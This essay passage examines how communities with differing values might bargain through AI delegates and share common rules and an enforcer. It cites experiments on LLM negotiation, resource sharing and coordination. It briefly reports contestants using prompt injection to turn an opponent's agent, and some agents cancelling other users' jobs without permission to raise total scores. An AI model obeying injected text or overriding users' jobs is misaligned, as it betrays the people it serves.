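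Bargaining also fails when a powerful party cannot commit to keeping its promises, a point Krier takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. Suppose an island with a strong navy agrees to leave its neighbour's fishing grounds alone in return for 10 a year. The neighbour then builds a fleet worth 100, and the next year the navy's owner demands 50. If the neighbour expects this, it never builds the fleet, and both islands are poorer. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits will make such a betrayal politically damaging. That could restrain a government whose citizens object to the betrayal, but publicity would do little to restrain one whose citizens share the gains. Forethought suggests that superintelligence could make contracts unbreakable. This would help here only if the strong island gave up control of whatever system enforces them.

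Some people also refuse to put a price on what is at stake, and offering them money can make them less willing to agree. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village, whether they would accept a nuclear waste store nearby. About 51% said yes, but support fell to about 25% when the researchers added an offer of yearly compensation. Many residents had apparently seen accepting the store as a civic duty, and the money made the offer seem like a bribe. In a 2007 study by Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues, Israeli settlers and Palestinians who held a disputed issue sacred reacted more angrily to a compromise when it came with money, and less angrily when the other side also gave up something it held sacred. An AI delegate that automatically put a price on everything would keep provoking such reactions, so it would need to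 identify when to offer an apology or a matching sacrifice instead.

### How well AI agents strike deals

Agents built on current language models usually reach agreement. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a total payment, but only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The agents made a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, ignoring delay.

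The agents were slow, however, taking about three rounds on average when perfectly rational players would have needed 1.25. Under the experiment's assumed penalty for waiting, this delay destroyed 21% to 34% of the possible gains. That penalty is probably too harsh for machines that can exchange offers in seconds, and Liang and Xu treat it as a stress test.

In 19.2% of negotiations between the least capable models, one party accepted a contract on which it lost money, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the best. Simple software that checks every contract for a loss before an agent signs it would prevent most of these losses.

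The choice of AI supplier also affected how the gains were split. When both sides used the same company's models, the buyer's average share was 40% with OpenAI, 50% with Google and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba's best model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models, despite being highly capable. Two islands could therefore sign a treaty without noticing that its terms depended partly on which company's model each had rented.

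Each side's apparent patience had the largest effect on the shares, explaining 90% of the variation that came from the experiment's factors. The person who deploys an agent can tell it to be patient, however much delay harms them. A community would gain by making its delegate more patient than the community itself is, and its neighbour would have the same incentive, so both might wait far too long.

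Specialised training could make bargaining power more unequal. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a medium-sized model trained by trial and error, with rewards for good deals. It extracted more than twice the share of the gains that far larger general models did. Such training would help a small community that can afford it, but disadvantage one that relies on an ordinary assistant. A ban on one side's training would be hard to enforce, so the common public delegate that Krier suggests would have to be good at bargaining as well as free.

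*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier tournament that tested negotiating style. In it, 253 people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations with each other. Friendly agents reached more deals but got less from each one, while dominant agents got more. Some contestants used prompt injection, which means putting text in a message that makes the other side's agent follow new instructions. An agent could therefore end up working for the other side just by reading its messages, a risk human diplomats have not faced. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now long outdated model, and newer models may resist such tricks better.

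### Agents that share a resource

Striking a deal between a buyer and a seller is simpler than sharing something among many users. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served all users with teams of agents that each served a different user.

In one set of tests, between 4 and 16 researchers each gave an agent a list of jobs to run overnight. The jobs needed more computing than the researchers' shared budget allowed, and some mattered far more than others. The agents could message each other and start, shrink or cancel jobs. The table shows how much of the best possible value the agents achieved with two of Anthropic's models.

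| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could talk | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that could not talk | 7% | 2% |

Talking helped a lot but closed less than half of the gap. Larger teams did worse partly because most agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. By contrast, agents built on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than runs of the same task without it. The agents improved the total by overriding one another, which is a problem for anyone who wants both efficiency and respect for each user's rights.

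Teams did better with a leader, an extra agent that had no jobs of its own and was told to rank everyone's jobs by value. With a leader, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

In the clinic tests, patients with urgent needs called when the calendar was already full. To fit one in, an agent had to move a routine patient's appointment and tell that patient the new time. When the relevant facts arrived over several calls, separate agents using Opus 5 succeeded in 70.2% of cases and the coordinators in 84.6%. The rates were 44.8% and 59.6% with Sonnet 5, and 56.9% and 92.6% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. In 80% of the Opus 5 team's failures on these cases, some agent had all the facts by the end, so missing information was often not the cause. The agents tended to offer the urgent patient a later date, or with Sonnet 5 a waiting list or self-care advice, instead of moving a routine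 appointment.

Three instructions closed the gap:

- Never pass an urgent patient on to an alternative to a visit that day.
- Act on information about a patient even if it comes from another caller, such as a relative, and look up that patient's record.
- Make the booking before ending the call.

Across all the clinic cases, the teams' success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. The coordinators had scored 84.3% and 74.2%, but apparently without the same instructions, so the comparison somewhat favors the teams. Still, the improvement shows that separate agents can work together well when they know whose needs come first.

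Communities with different values may lack that knowledge. Everyone at the clinic could accept that an emergency matters more than a check-up, and the leader in the computing tests could rank jobs because deadlines and consequences made their importance fairly clear. The users in these tests wanted different things but did not hold different moral views. If one island wanted the computing for prayers and the other for films, a leader could not rank the jobs without taking sides. The tests also did not test Coase's idea, because the agents had no money to buy time from each other. Prices might have improved the results, as they did in the blog simulation.

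Agents can also waste a resource because they think alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each agent one job to send to either of two servers, one of which had just recovered from a failure. The agents could not see each other's choices. In the final round, nine agents remained. The recovered server could take six jobs and the other could take two, so a well-organised group could finish eight.

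When every agent saw proof that the recovered server was working, four of the five models sent nearly all their jobs there. They finished about six jobs and left the smaller server idle. The fifth, a Gemini model, sent too many jobs to the smaller server and finished 4.88 on average. If each agent had chosen at random, with a 74% chance of picking the recovered server, they would have finished an average of 7.4.

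As one simple remedy, Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different random number without saying what it was for. The average rose from 6.00 to 7.38 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and from 4.88 to 7.42 with the Gemini model, because different numbers led agents to choose differently. Giving every agent in a group the same number did not have this effect. Two other models almost entirely ignored the numbers. Rules specifying which server each agent should use also worked for some models.

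The same thing could happen to islands that share several fishing grounds. If all their delegates run on the same model and receive the same report that cod have returned to the northern bank, every boat may go there at once. Communities that use different models, or that have agreed on a rota, would be safer. In Ostrom's experiments, people did much better once they could talk and make promises, but these agents weren't allowed to do either.

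### Trade between moral views

Communities can also make trades based on their different moral views. The philosopher Toby Ord called this "moral trade" in a 2015 article. In one of his examples, a vegetarian cares most about animals and a friend cares most about global poverty. The friend agrees to give up meat if the vegetarian gives money to a charity for the poor. Each thinks the world is better as a result, although neither has changed the other's mind. The islands' deal over the bawdy play, which resolved Sen's paradox, was also a moral trade.

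Opponents can also agree to stop funding efforts that cancel each other out. If two islands each spend 1,000 on missionaries to the other and convert equally few people, both could give the money to a hospital instead. Ord pointed out that each side must trust that the other will keep its promise, and that the other would not have done the same thing without the deal. AI monitoring could help check whether promises are kept, but it is much harder to verify what a community would have done without the deal.

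Forethought's essay on compromise explains that trades produce the largest gains when something matters greatly to one side and little to the other. Suppose giving digital servants a day off each week would cost their owners 5 and be worth 50 to neighbours who worry about the servants' welfare. If the neighbours paid the owners 20, both sides would be better off. A small minority could improve many lives this way, as long as most people were indifferent to the servants rather than actively wanting them to work.

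Some gains come from what MacAskill and Moorhouse call hybrid goods, which satisfy two moral views at once. One group might care only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, and they could build a society whose members were both blissful and wise. Suppose each group has 10 units of resources, worth 10 to it if spent alone. If each unit spent on the shared society gives both groups 80% of the value they would get by spending it alone, the combined 20 units are worth 16 to each group. If that figure were below 50%, both groups would do better apart.

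Similar views can therefore leave less room for trade than very different ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who both think worship is supremely important but worship different gods, so no act of worship can serve both. Either could more easily make a deal with an environmentalist, who wants something else entirely. Rival branches of one faith may be in the same position, which would explain the conflict between Catholic and Lutheran princes better than a general theory that differences cause conflict.

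The prospects for compromise are worst when both sides want as much as possible of one very specific thing. Each side then has an exact use for every unit of resources, so almost any compromise wastes most of them from at least one side's point of view. Such values also make war more tempting. MacAskill and Moorhouse think these values may become more common, partly because superintelligent advisers may lead more people to adopt them.

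### When bargaining becomes extortion

Anyone who can make binding deals about what others care about can also threaten it. Coase noticed a mild version of this, in which a cattle-raiser may enlarge his herd so that a farmer will pay him more to reduce it. Coase treated this as manoeuvring before an agreement, with no effect on the final number of cattle. This was reasonable because the value of the crops and the $9 price of a fence limited what the raiser could demand.

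Moral concerns often have no such limit. If neighbours pay for the digital servants' day off, the owners have a reason to create more servants, or to treat them worse before the next negotiation. At some point, an offer to behave better in return for money becomes a threat to behave worse if nobody pays. The payment can be the same in both cases, but the difference is what would have happened if nobody had been there to pay. An honest trade leaves both sides at least as well off as if they had never met, whereas the victim of a threat would rather the other side had not existed, even if nobody carries the threat out.

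A few threats, if carried out, could outweigh many good trades. Suppose the communities spend 95% of their resources on things they value and 5% on carrying out threats. If each unit spent on harm cancels the value of ten units spent on good, the total is 95 − 50 = 45, less than half of the 100 possible without threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that many moral views weigh bad things more heavily than good ones. They also fear that decent people would lose resources to extortion because they would be less willing to make threats themselves. They admit that they have not studied the subject deeply. Researchers have published little about it, partly because describing threats could encourage people to make them.

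A community might protect itself by instructing its AI delegate never to give in to threats. If everyone knows that the instruction cannot change, others gain nothing by threatening the community. But the other side can use the same technology to instruct its delegate to carry out every threat, and if both sides give these instructions, the threatened harm happens. Refusing to give in is also harder when the threat is against a third party, such as an animal, than when it is against the community's own property.

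The entitlement is a more reliable protection. Where the law forbids cruelty to animals, nobody has a right to be cruel that they could demand payment for giving up. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. Two islands would also have to agree on what counts as cruelty, and the servants' owners may sincerely believe that a contented servant is not being mistreated.

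## Common minimum rules and who enforces them

Common minimum rules are the few rules that bind every community, whatever its values. A law against cruelty, for example, prevents extortion only if it also binds communities where people want to be cruel. All the arrangements described so far need some common rules. Nozick would suppress conquerors, Kukathas would forbid communities to hold members by force, and AI delegates need courts to enforce their deals. Groundwater pumpers in the Raymond Basin wrote their own agreement, but it worked partly because a judge could bind the company that refused to sign.

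### Harms that nobody can repair afterwards

Compensation lets farmers who lose a crop to smoke plant again, but it fails when the victims are dead or the damage exceeds what anyone can pay. Suppose a laboratory worth $1 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of releasing a virus that would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the owners can lose only the laboratory. Their expected loss from lawsuits is therefore $1 million a year, and the threat of being sued gives them no reason to spend more than that on safety. Compulsory insurance would give them reason to spend more, but no insurer could pay $10 trillion either.

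Krier would leave catastrophic risks to the state because bargaining fails there too. Someone who plans to release a plague is not looking for a deal, and AI delegates cannot put a price on what Krier calls a "recipe for ruin", such as an easy way to make nuclear bombs or a devastating pathogen.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey because they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough to build one.

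Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no one can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if it required great personal sacrifice. If one adult in ten million were like this, a world of five billion adults would contain 500 of them.

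An archipelago is meant to let people with unusual aims live together, so it would preserve a variety of motives. The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo was this kind of value community, with a compound near Mount Fuji and a leader who predicted the end of the world. In 1995 its members released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway and killed 14 people. Bostrom notes that the group had also tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

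If each of a thousand communities has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a global disaster, one is likely within a year. To keep the chance below 10% over a century, each community would have to hold its risk to about one in a million per year. If 999 of them manage this but the last runs a 1% risk per year, that one community has a 63% chance of causing a disaster over the century, compared with about 10% for all the others together. A rule against such risks therefore does little good if even one community can opt out.

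Bostrom considers his hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. His doubts are a weak reason to allow such weapons, because a ban does little harm if nobody ever finds an easy way to make them. They are a better reason to limit the surveillance people accept to enforce the ban.

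### Four candidate rules

Communities with opposed values can share a reason to ban weapons of mass destruction, because a plague would kill people in all of them. A small community might still want such a weapon to deter a larger neighbour. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. The ban is therefore much easier to accept if it applies to everyone and someone reliably stops conquest.

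The ban also needs a workable boundary, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons. Bostrom suggests a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that people would not need their own synthesis machines. This would restrict equipment without regulating anyone's beliefs, but a community that distrusted the companies would still have to depend on them.

Nearly every community would gain from a ban on conquest, except those that hope to conquer others. But a ban on invasion could also prevent the rescue of people whose own government is killing them. Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia in 1979 overthrew the Khmer Rouge, who had caused the deaths of well over a million people, yet most governments condemned it as aggression. A community that cares about victims elsewhere may accept a ban on invasion only if some other rule protects those victims.

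A right to leave is more divisive. When the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, Saudi Arabia abstained, partly because the text included a right to change religion. Pakistan's foreign minister supported that right and argued that the Qur'an leaves people free to believe or disbelieve. Even a community that regards leaving the faith as a catastrophe may have a reason to accept a right to leave, because it will want a way out for any fellow believers living under other rulers. Catholic and Lutheran princes accepted emigration at Augsburg for roughly this reason. A narrow rule against holding adults by force therefore has a fair chance of acceptance, but a wider rule that also provided the schooling and money Okin thought a realistic right requires has much less.

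Some people cannot leave their community, and communities agree on rules to protect them only when the rules are vague. Every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, but several governments reserved the right not to apply any provision that conflicts with Islamic law. Louisiana and New York could both sign a rule that protects the helpless and still disagree about whether it covers a fetus. The most that opposed communities could plausibly accept is a ban on killing, maiming, starving or enslaving people who have been born. That ban would not protect animals or digital minds, and communities that care about them would see this as a terrible failure.

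### Whether the rules impose liberal values

A traditional community can object that this list is liberalism under another name. A right to leave puts the individual before the group, which many such communities reject. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* acknowledges that people already disagree about where preventing domination ends and imposing values begins, for example over religious education and how communities punish their members. It adds that the line may become harder to draw if whoever intervenes is far more capable than the community.

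In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same basic rules, each for moral reasons drawn from their own beliefs. The Amish and Hutterites, for example, could accept a right to leave their communities on religious grounds. They hold that baptism counts only if an adult freely chooses it, so forcing people to be baptised would defeat its purpose.

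Rawls expected such agreement only among "reasonable" views, whose followers already want fair terms with people who disagree. That leaves out some of the communities most likely to cause trouble. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he asked less of foreign societies. He thought liberal peoples should tolerate a society with an official religion and unequal rights to hold office, as long as it was peaceful, respected a short list of human rights and let people emigrate. The list includes the right to life, freedom from slavery and some liberty of conscience, so it comes close to the four rules above.

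Other philosophers think communities can do without a moral consensus. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), John Gray argued for a modus vivendi, meaning terms of peace that people accept because they prefer them to conflict. On this view, a community can still believe that its neighbours are damned, as long as it would rather trade with them than fight them.

Rawls objected that a truce lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it. Gray's defenders can reply that habits of coexistence often outlive the conditions that produced them, and Rawls himself thought that religious toleration in Europe began as a truce and only later became a principle. A more serious weakness is that a truce serves those who negotiate it. The treaty of Augsburg left out the Calvinists, and a treaty between the leaders of two islands might do nothing for the girl who wants to leave. Fear of war may be enough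 to maintain bans on conquest and doomsday weapons, but protection for people inside a community will probably hold only if some of its own members believe in it.

### The enforcer nobody can leave

The enforcer has to reach every community, because a community that could leave its reach could also escape the rules. Communities therefore can't protect themselves from the enforcer by leaving, and no higher authority can hold it to its promises. If the enforcer had a 0.5% chance each year of falling to people who would use it to rule everyone, the chance over a century would be 39%. Its capture would be an irreversible disaster, so people who want an enforcer to prevent such disasters have to count this risk too.

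One safeguard is to divide control of the common force. Suppose five communities each hold a key to it. Each has a 10% chance of falling under leaders who would misuse the force, and a separate 10% chance of falling under leaders who would refuse to use it in an emergency. If any one key is enough to use the force, there is a 41% chance that someone can misuse it. If all five keys are needed, there is a 41% chance that someone can block its use in an emergency. If three are needed, both chances fall below 1%. This works only if the communities fail independently. If all five relied on the same AI model for advice, one hidden flaw could mislead them all.

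Until now, the people who carry out rulers' orders have also limited those rulers' power, because they could refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. An enforcer that relied on AI systems would not face such refusals unless developers built the systems to reject unlawful orders. The systems could, for instance, act only on commands that three of the five communities had signed.

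Mutual inspection lets communities check on each other without giving all the information to one central body. Since the early 1990s, Argentina and Brazil, once rivals, have sent inspectors to each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency they set up. By contrast, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it while running a huge secret weapons programme. Anthrax that leaked from one of its laboratories in 1979 killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. AI could make inspection less intrusive by reporting only whether a laboratory's records showed a violation. The inspected community would need to be able to check the software before letting it in.

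Krier would also build the law into AI agents, so that no agent could help its owner obtain materials for a biological weapon. This would stop people who rely on commercial agents, but not a community that trained its own.

### Whether narrow mandates stay narrow

American history gives little reason to rely on the most obvious safeguard, limiting the enforcer to a short list of tasks. In 1788 James Madison assured voters that the new federal government's powers would be "few and defined". Federal spending grew from about 3% of the economy in 1929 to about 23% in 2024.

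Much of the legal expansion came through the power to regulate trade between states. In the 1940s, federal rules allowed an Ohio farmer, Roscoe Filburn, to grow about 11 acres of wheat. He planted 23 and said the extra was for his own farm. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), because a farmer who grows his own wheat buys less, and many such farmers together could affect the national price. The same reasoning would cover almost anything people do, since nearly every activity has some effect on outsiders when enough people do it. In 1995 the Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because it went beyond the trade power. Congress soon passed the ban again, adding only a requirement that the gun had moved in or affected interstate trade.

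Voters repeatedly chose this growth in federal power, especially during wars and the Depression. Congress also used its power over interstate trade in 1964 to ban racial segregation in hotels and restaurants. If the federal government had kept to the role Madison described, it would have left Black southerners to state governments that denied them equal rights.

The European Union has a procedure, known as the yellow card, designed to prevent such growth. Under the principle of subsidiarity, the EU should act in areas where it shares power with its members only if they cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. Since 2009 national parliaments have had eight weeks to object to each proposal. Each parliament has two votes, one per chamber if it has two chambers. If the objections reach 18 of the 54 votes, or 14 for policing and criminal justice, the European Commission, which drafts EU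 laws, must review the proposal and explain its decision.

The yearly figures in the European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) add up to 528 objections between 2010 and 2024. The yearly number peaked at 84 in 2013, fell to zero in 2019 and was 14 in 2024, six of them from Sweden's parliament. The most disputed proposal in 2024, on company taxation, drew six votes against it. IPEX, the platform through which national parliaments share their scrutiny of EU proposals, counted 18 objections in 2025, with no more than two against any proposal.

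Only three proposals had received a yellow card by the end of 2025, and the procedure did not clearly stop any of them. The European Commission withdrew the first, on the right to strike, in 2012. Its *Subsidiarity control mechanism* explains that the proposal was unlikely to win enough political support, and a Commission speaker told a European Committee of the Regions conference that it would be incorrect to credit the yellow card. The Commission kept the second, for a European public prosecutor, and the third, on workers posted abroad, to which 14 chambers in 11 countries had objected. Kreilinger (2016) explains that if more than half of the parliaments had objected to the third, either the Council of ministers or the European Parliament could have forced the Commission to withdraw it.

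The EU may seldom overstep its powers. National ministers vote on most EU laws, so a parliament can often get more by pressing its own minister. Parliaments also seem to prefer discussing a proposal's content to disputing the EU's right to make it, since IPEX recorded 377 comments on content in 2025. But the parliaments think the procedure is too weak. Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change* reports that they recommended a lower threshold and that the Commission opposed it. The Commission also decides what to do about objections to its own proposals, which is a poor way to limit its power.

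Courts have had more effect. In October 2024, the EU's Court of Justice annulled a rule that required lorries to return to their home country every eight weeks, because the legislators could not show they had enough evidence to judge whether it was proportionate. The same year, France's National Assembly challenged an asylum law, the first time a national chamber had asked the court to annul a law for breaching subsidiarity. An enforcer over many communities could face the same duty to show an independent court its evidence for any new rule it wanted.

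An enforcer's power may depend more on the money and force it controls than on the wording of its mandate. The EU makes law on a wide range of subjects, but its budget is about 1% of its members' income and it has no army, so it must rely on national governments to carry out most of its decisions. But an enforcer can also be too weak. Under the first American constitution, Congress could not tax, the states often failed to send the money it requested, and it struggled to pay its soldiers. A reasonable compromise would give the enforcer a fixed share of each community's income and require a vote of the communities to raise that share.

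### When one community outgrows the rest

Any of these limits could fail if one community became stronger than the enforcer. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* warns that even if everyone's wealth grows exponentially, the powerful may use a head start to lock in their advantage. At 3% annual growth, a community that starts five years early stays about 16% richer than the others. If AI lets economies double every year, the same head start makes it 32 times as rich.

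Suppose there are 100 communities of equal size. If their economies grew 3% a year, one of them would need a head start of about 155 years to match the other 99 combined, but if they doubled every year, it would need less than seven years. Sanctions would do little harm to a community with that lead, and it could probably build a larger force than the enforcer's.

Differences in values make such gaps more likely. The Amish adopt technology slowly because of their beliefs, and other communities might reject AI altogether. If staying independent requires adopting AI as fast as possible, these communities will have to give up either their way of life or their security.

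Bostrom cites the European conquest of the Americas and Australia as an example of what can happen when one side has far better technology. But a lead does not always end in conquest. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to take over the world, although it was tired of war and had few bombs. Spying helped the Soviet Union catch up, but Bostrom thinks it would have taken only a year or two longer without it. If AI methods spread as easily, most leads will be short, but leads may last longer if the leader's AI systems mainly improve the leader's own AI.

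The best time to agree on limits is before anyone knows which community will pull ahead. If 100 communities are equally likely to do so, each has a 99% chance of needing protection from the leader, and so has a strong reason to sign. The eventual leader loses that reason once its lead is clear, so the communities would need to give the enforcer something the leader could not quickly replace, such as joint control of the factories that make advanced chips.

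### Whether defence will be cheaper than attack

A small enforcer could be enough if each community can defend itself with few resources, as the survey assumes in its cooperative futures.

One reason to expect attack to be cheaper than defence is that an attacker needs to succeed only once. Bostrom imagines a pathogen that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions after a single release. Having many small communities makes defence more expensive in total. If an attack costs $1 million and protecting one community against it costs $100,000, protecting 1,000 communities costs $100 million, which is 100 times the cost of the attack. Abundance may also revive the motive for conquest. Some scholars think wars have become rarer partly because seizing land brings little profit in a modern economy. Bostrom notes that automated manufacturing could make physical resources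 more valuable, and land and minerals are what an invader can most easily take.

Those who expect defence to win can answer that communities can share its cost. Once scientists have designed a vaccine, every community can use it, and better air filters work against any airborne germ. Nuclear history also partly supports their view. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers could retaliate after a surprise attack, largely because submarines were hard to find, and many strategists think this made war less likely. But that stability depended on technology. Bostrom imagines a method of tracking submarines that would have made it safest to strike first, and AI could conceivably make such tracking possible by combining readings from thousands of sensors.

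Experts have misjudged the balance before. In 1914 most European general staffs expected whoever attacked first to win quickly, but their armies spent years in trenches. The balance will probably also differ from one threat to another, so a community could be safe from invasion but vulnerable to a virus.

That difference should determine how much power the enforcer gets. An enforcer guarding against armies may need only to watch borders and help whoever is attacked, but one guarding against home-made viruses would have to monitor what happens inside every community. Some communities would then lose much of what they formed to protect. According to the survey, people who fear misuse most will tolerate concentrated power, while those who fear an irreversible mistake prefer to keep power dispersed.

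Some of these powers could be temporary. In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability closes when protection becomes affordable, so inspectors who search for a particular kind of virus would no longer be needed once a vaccine against it was available everywhere. But emergency powers tend to persist. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. Inspections are more likely to end on time if they stop automatically unless most of the inspected communities vote to continue them.
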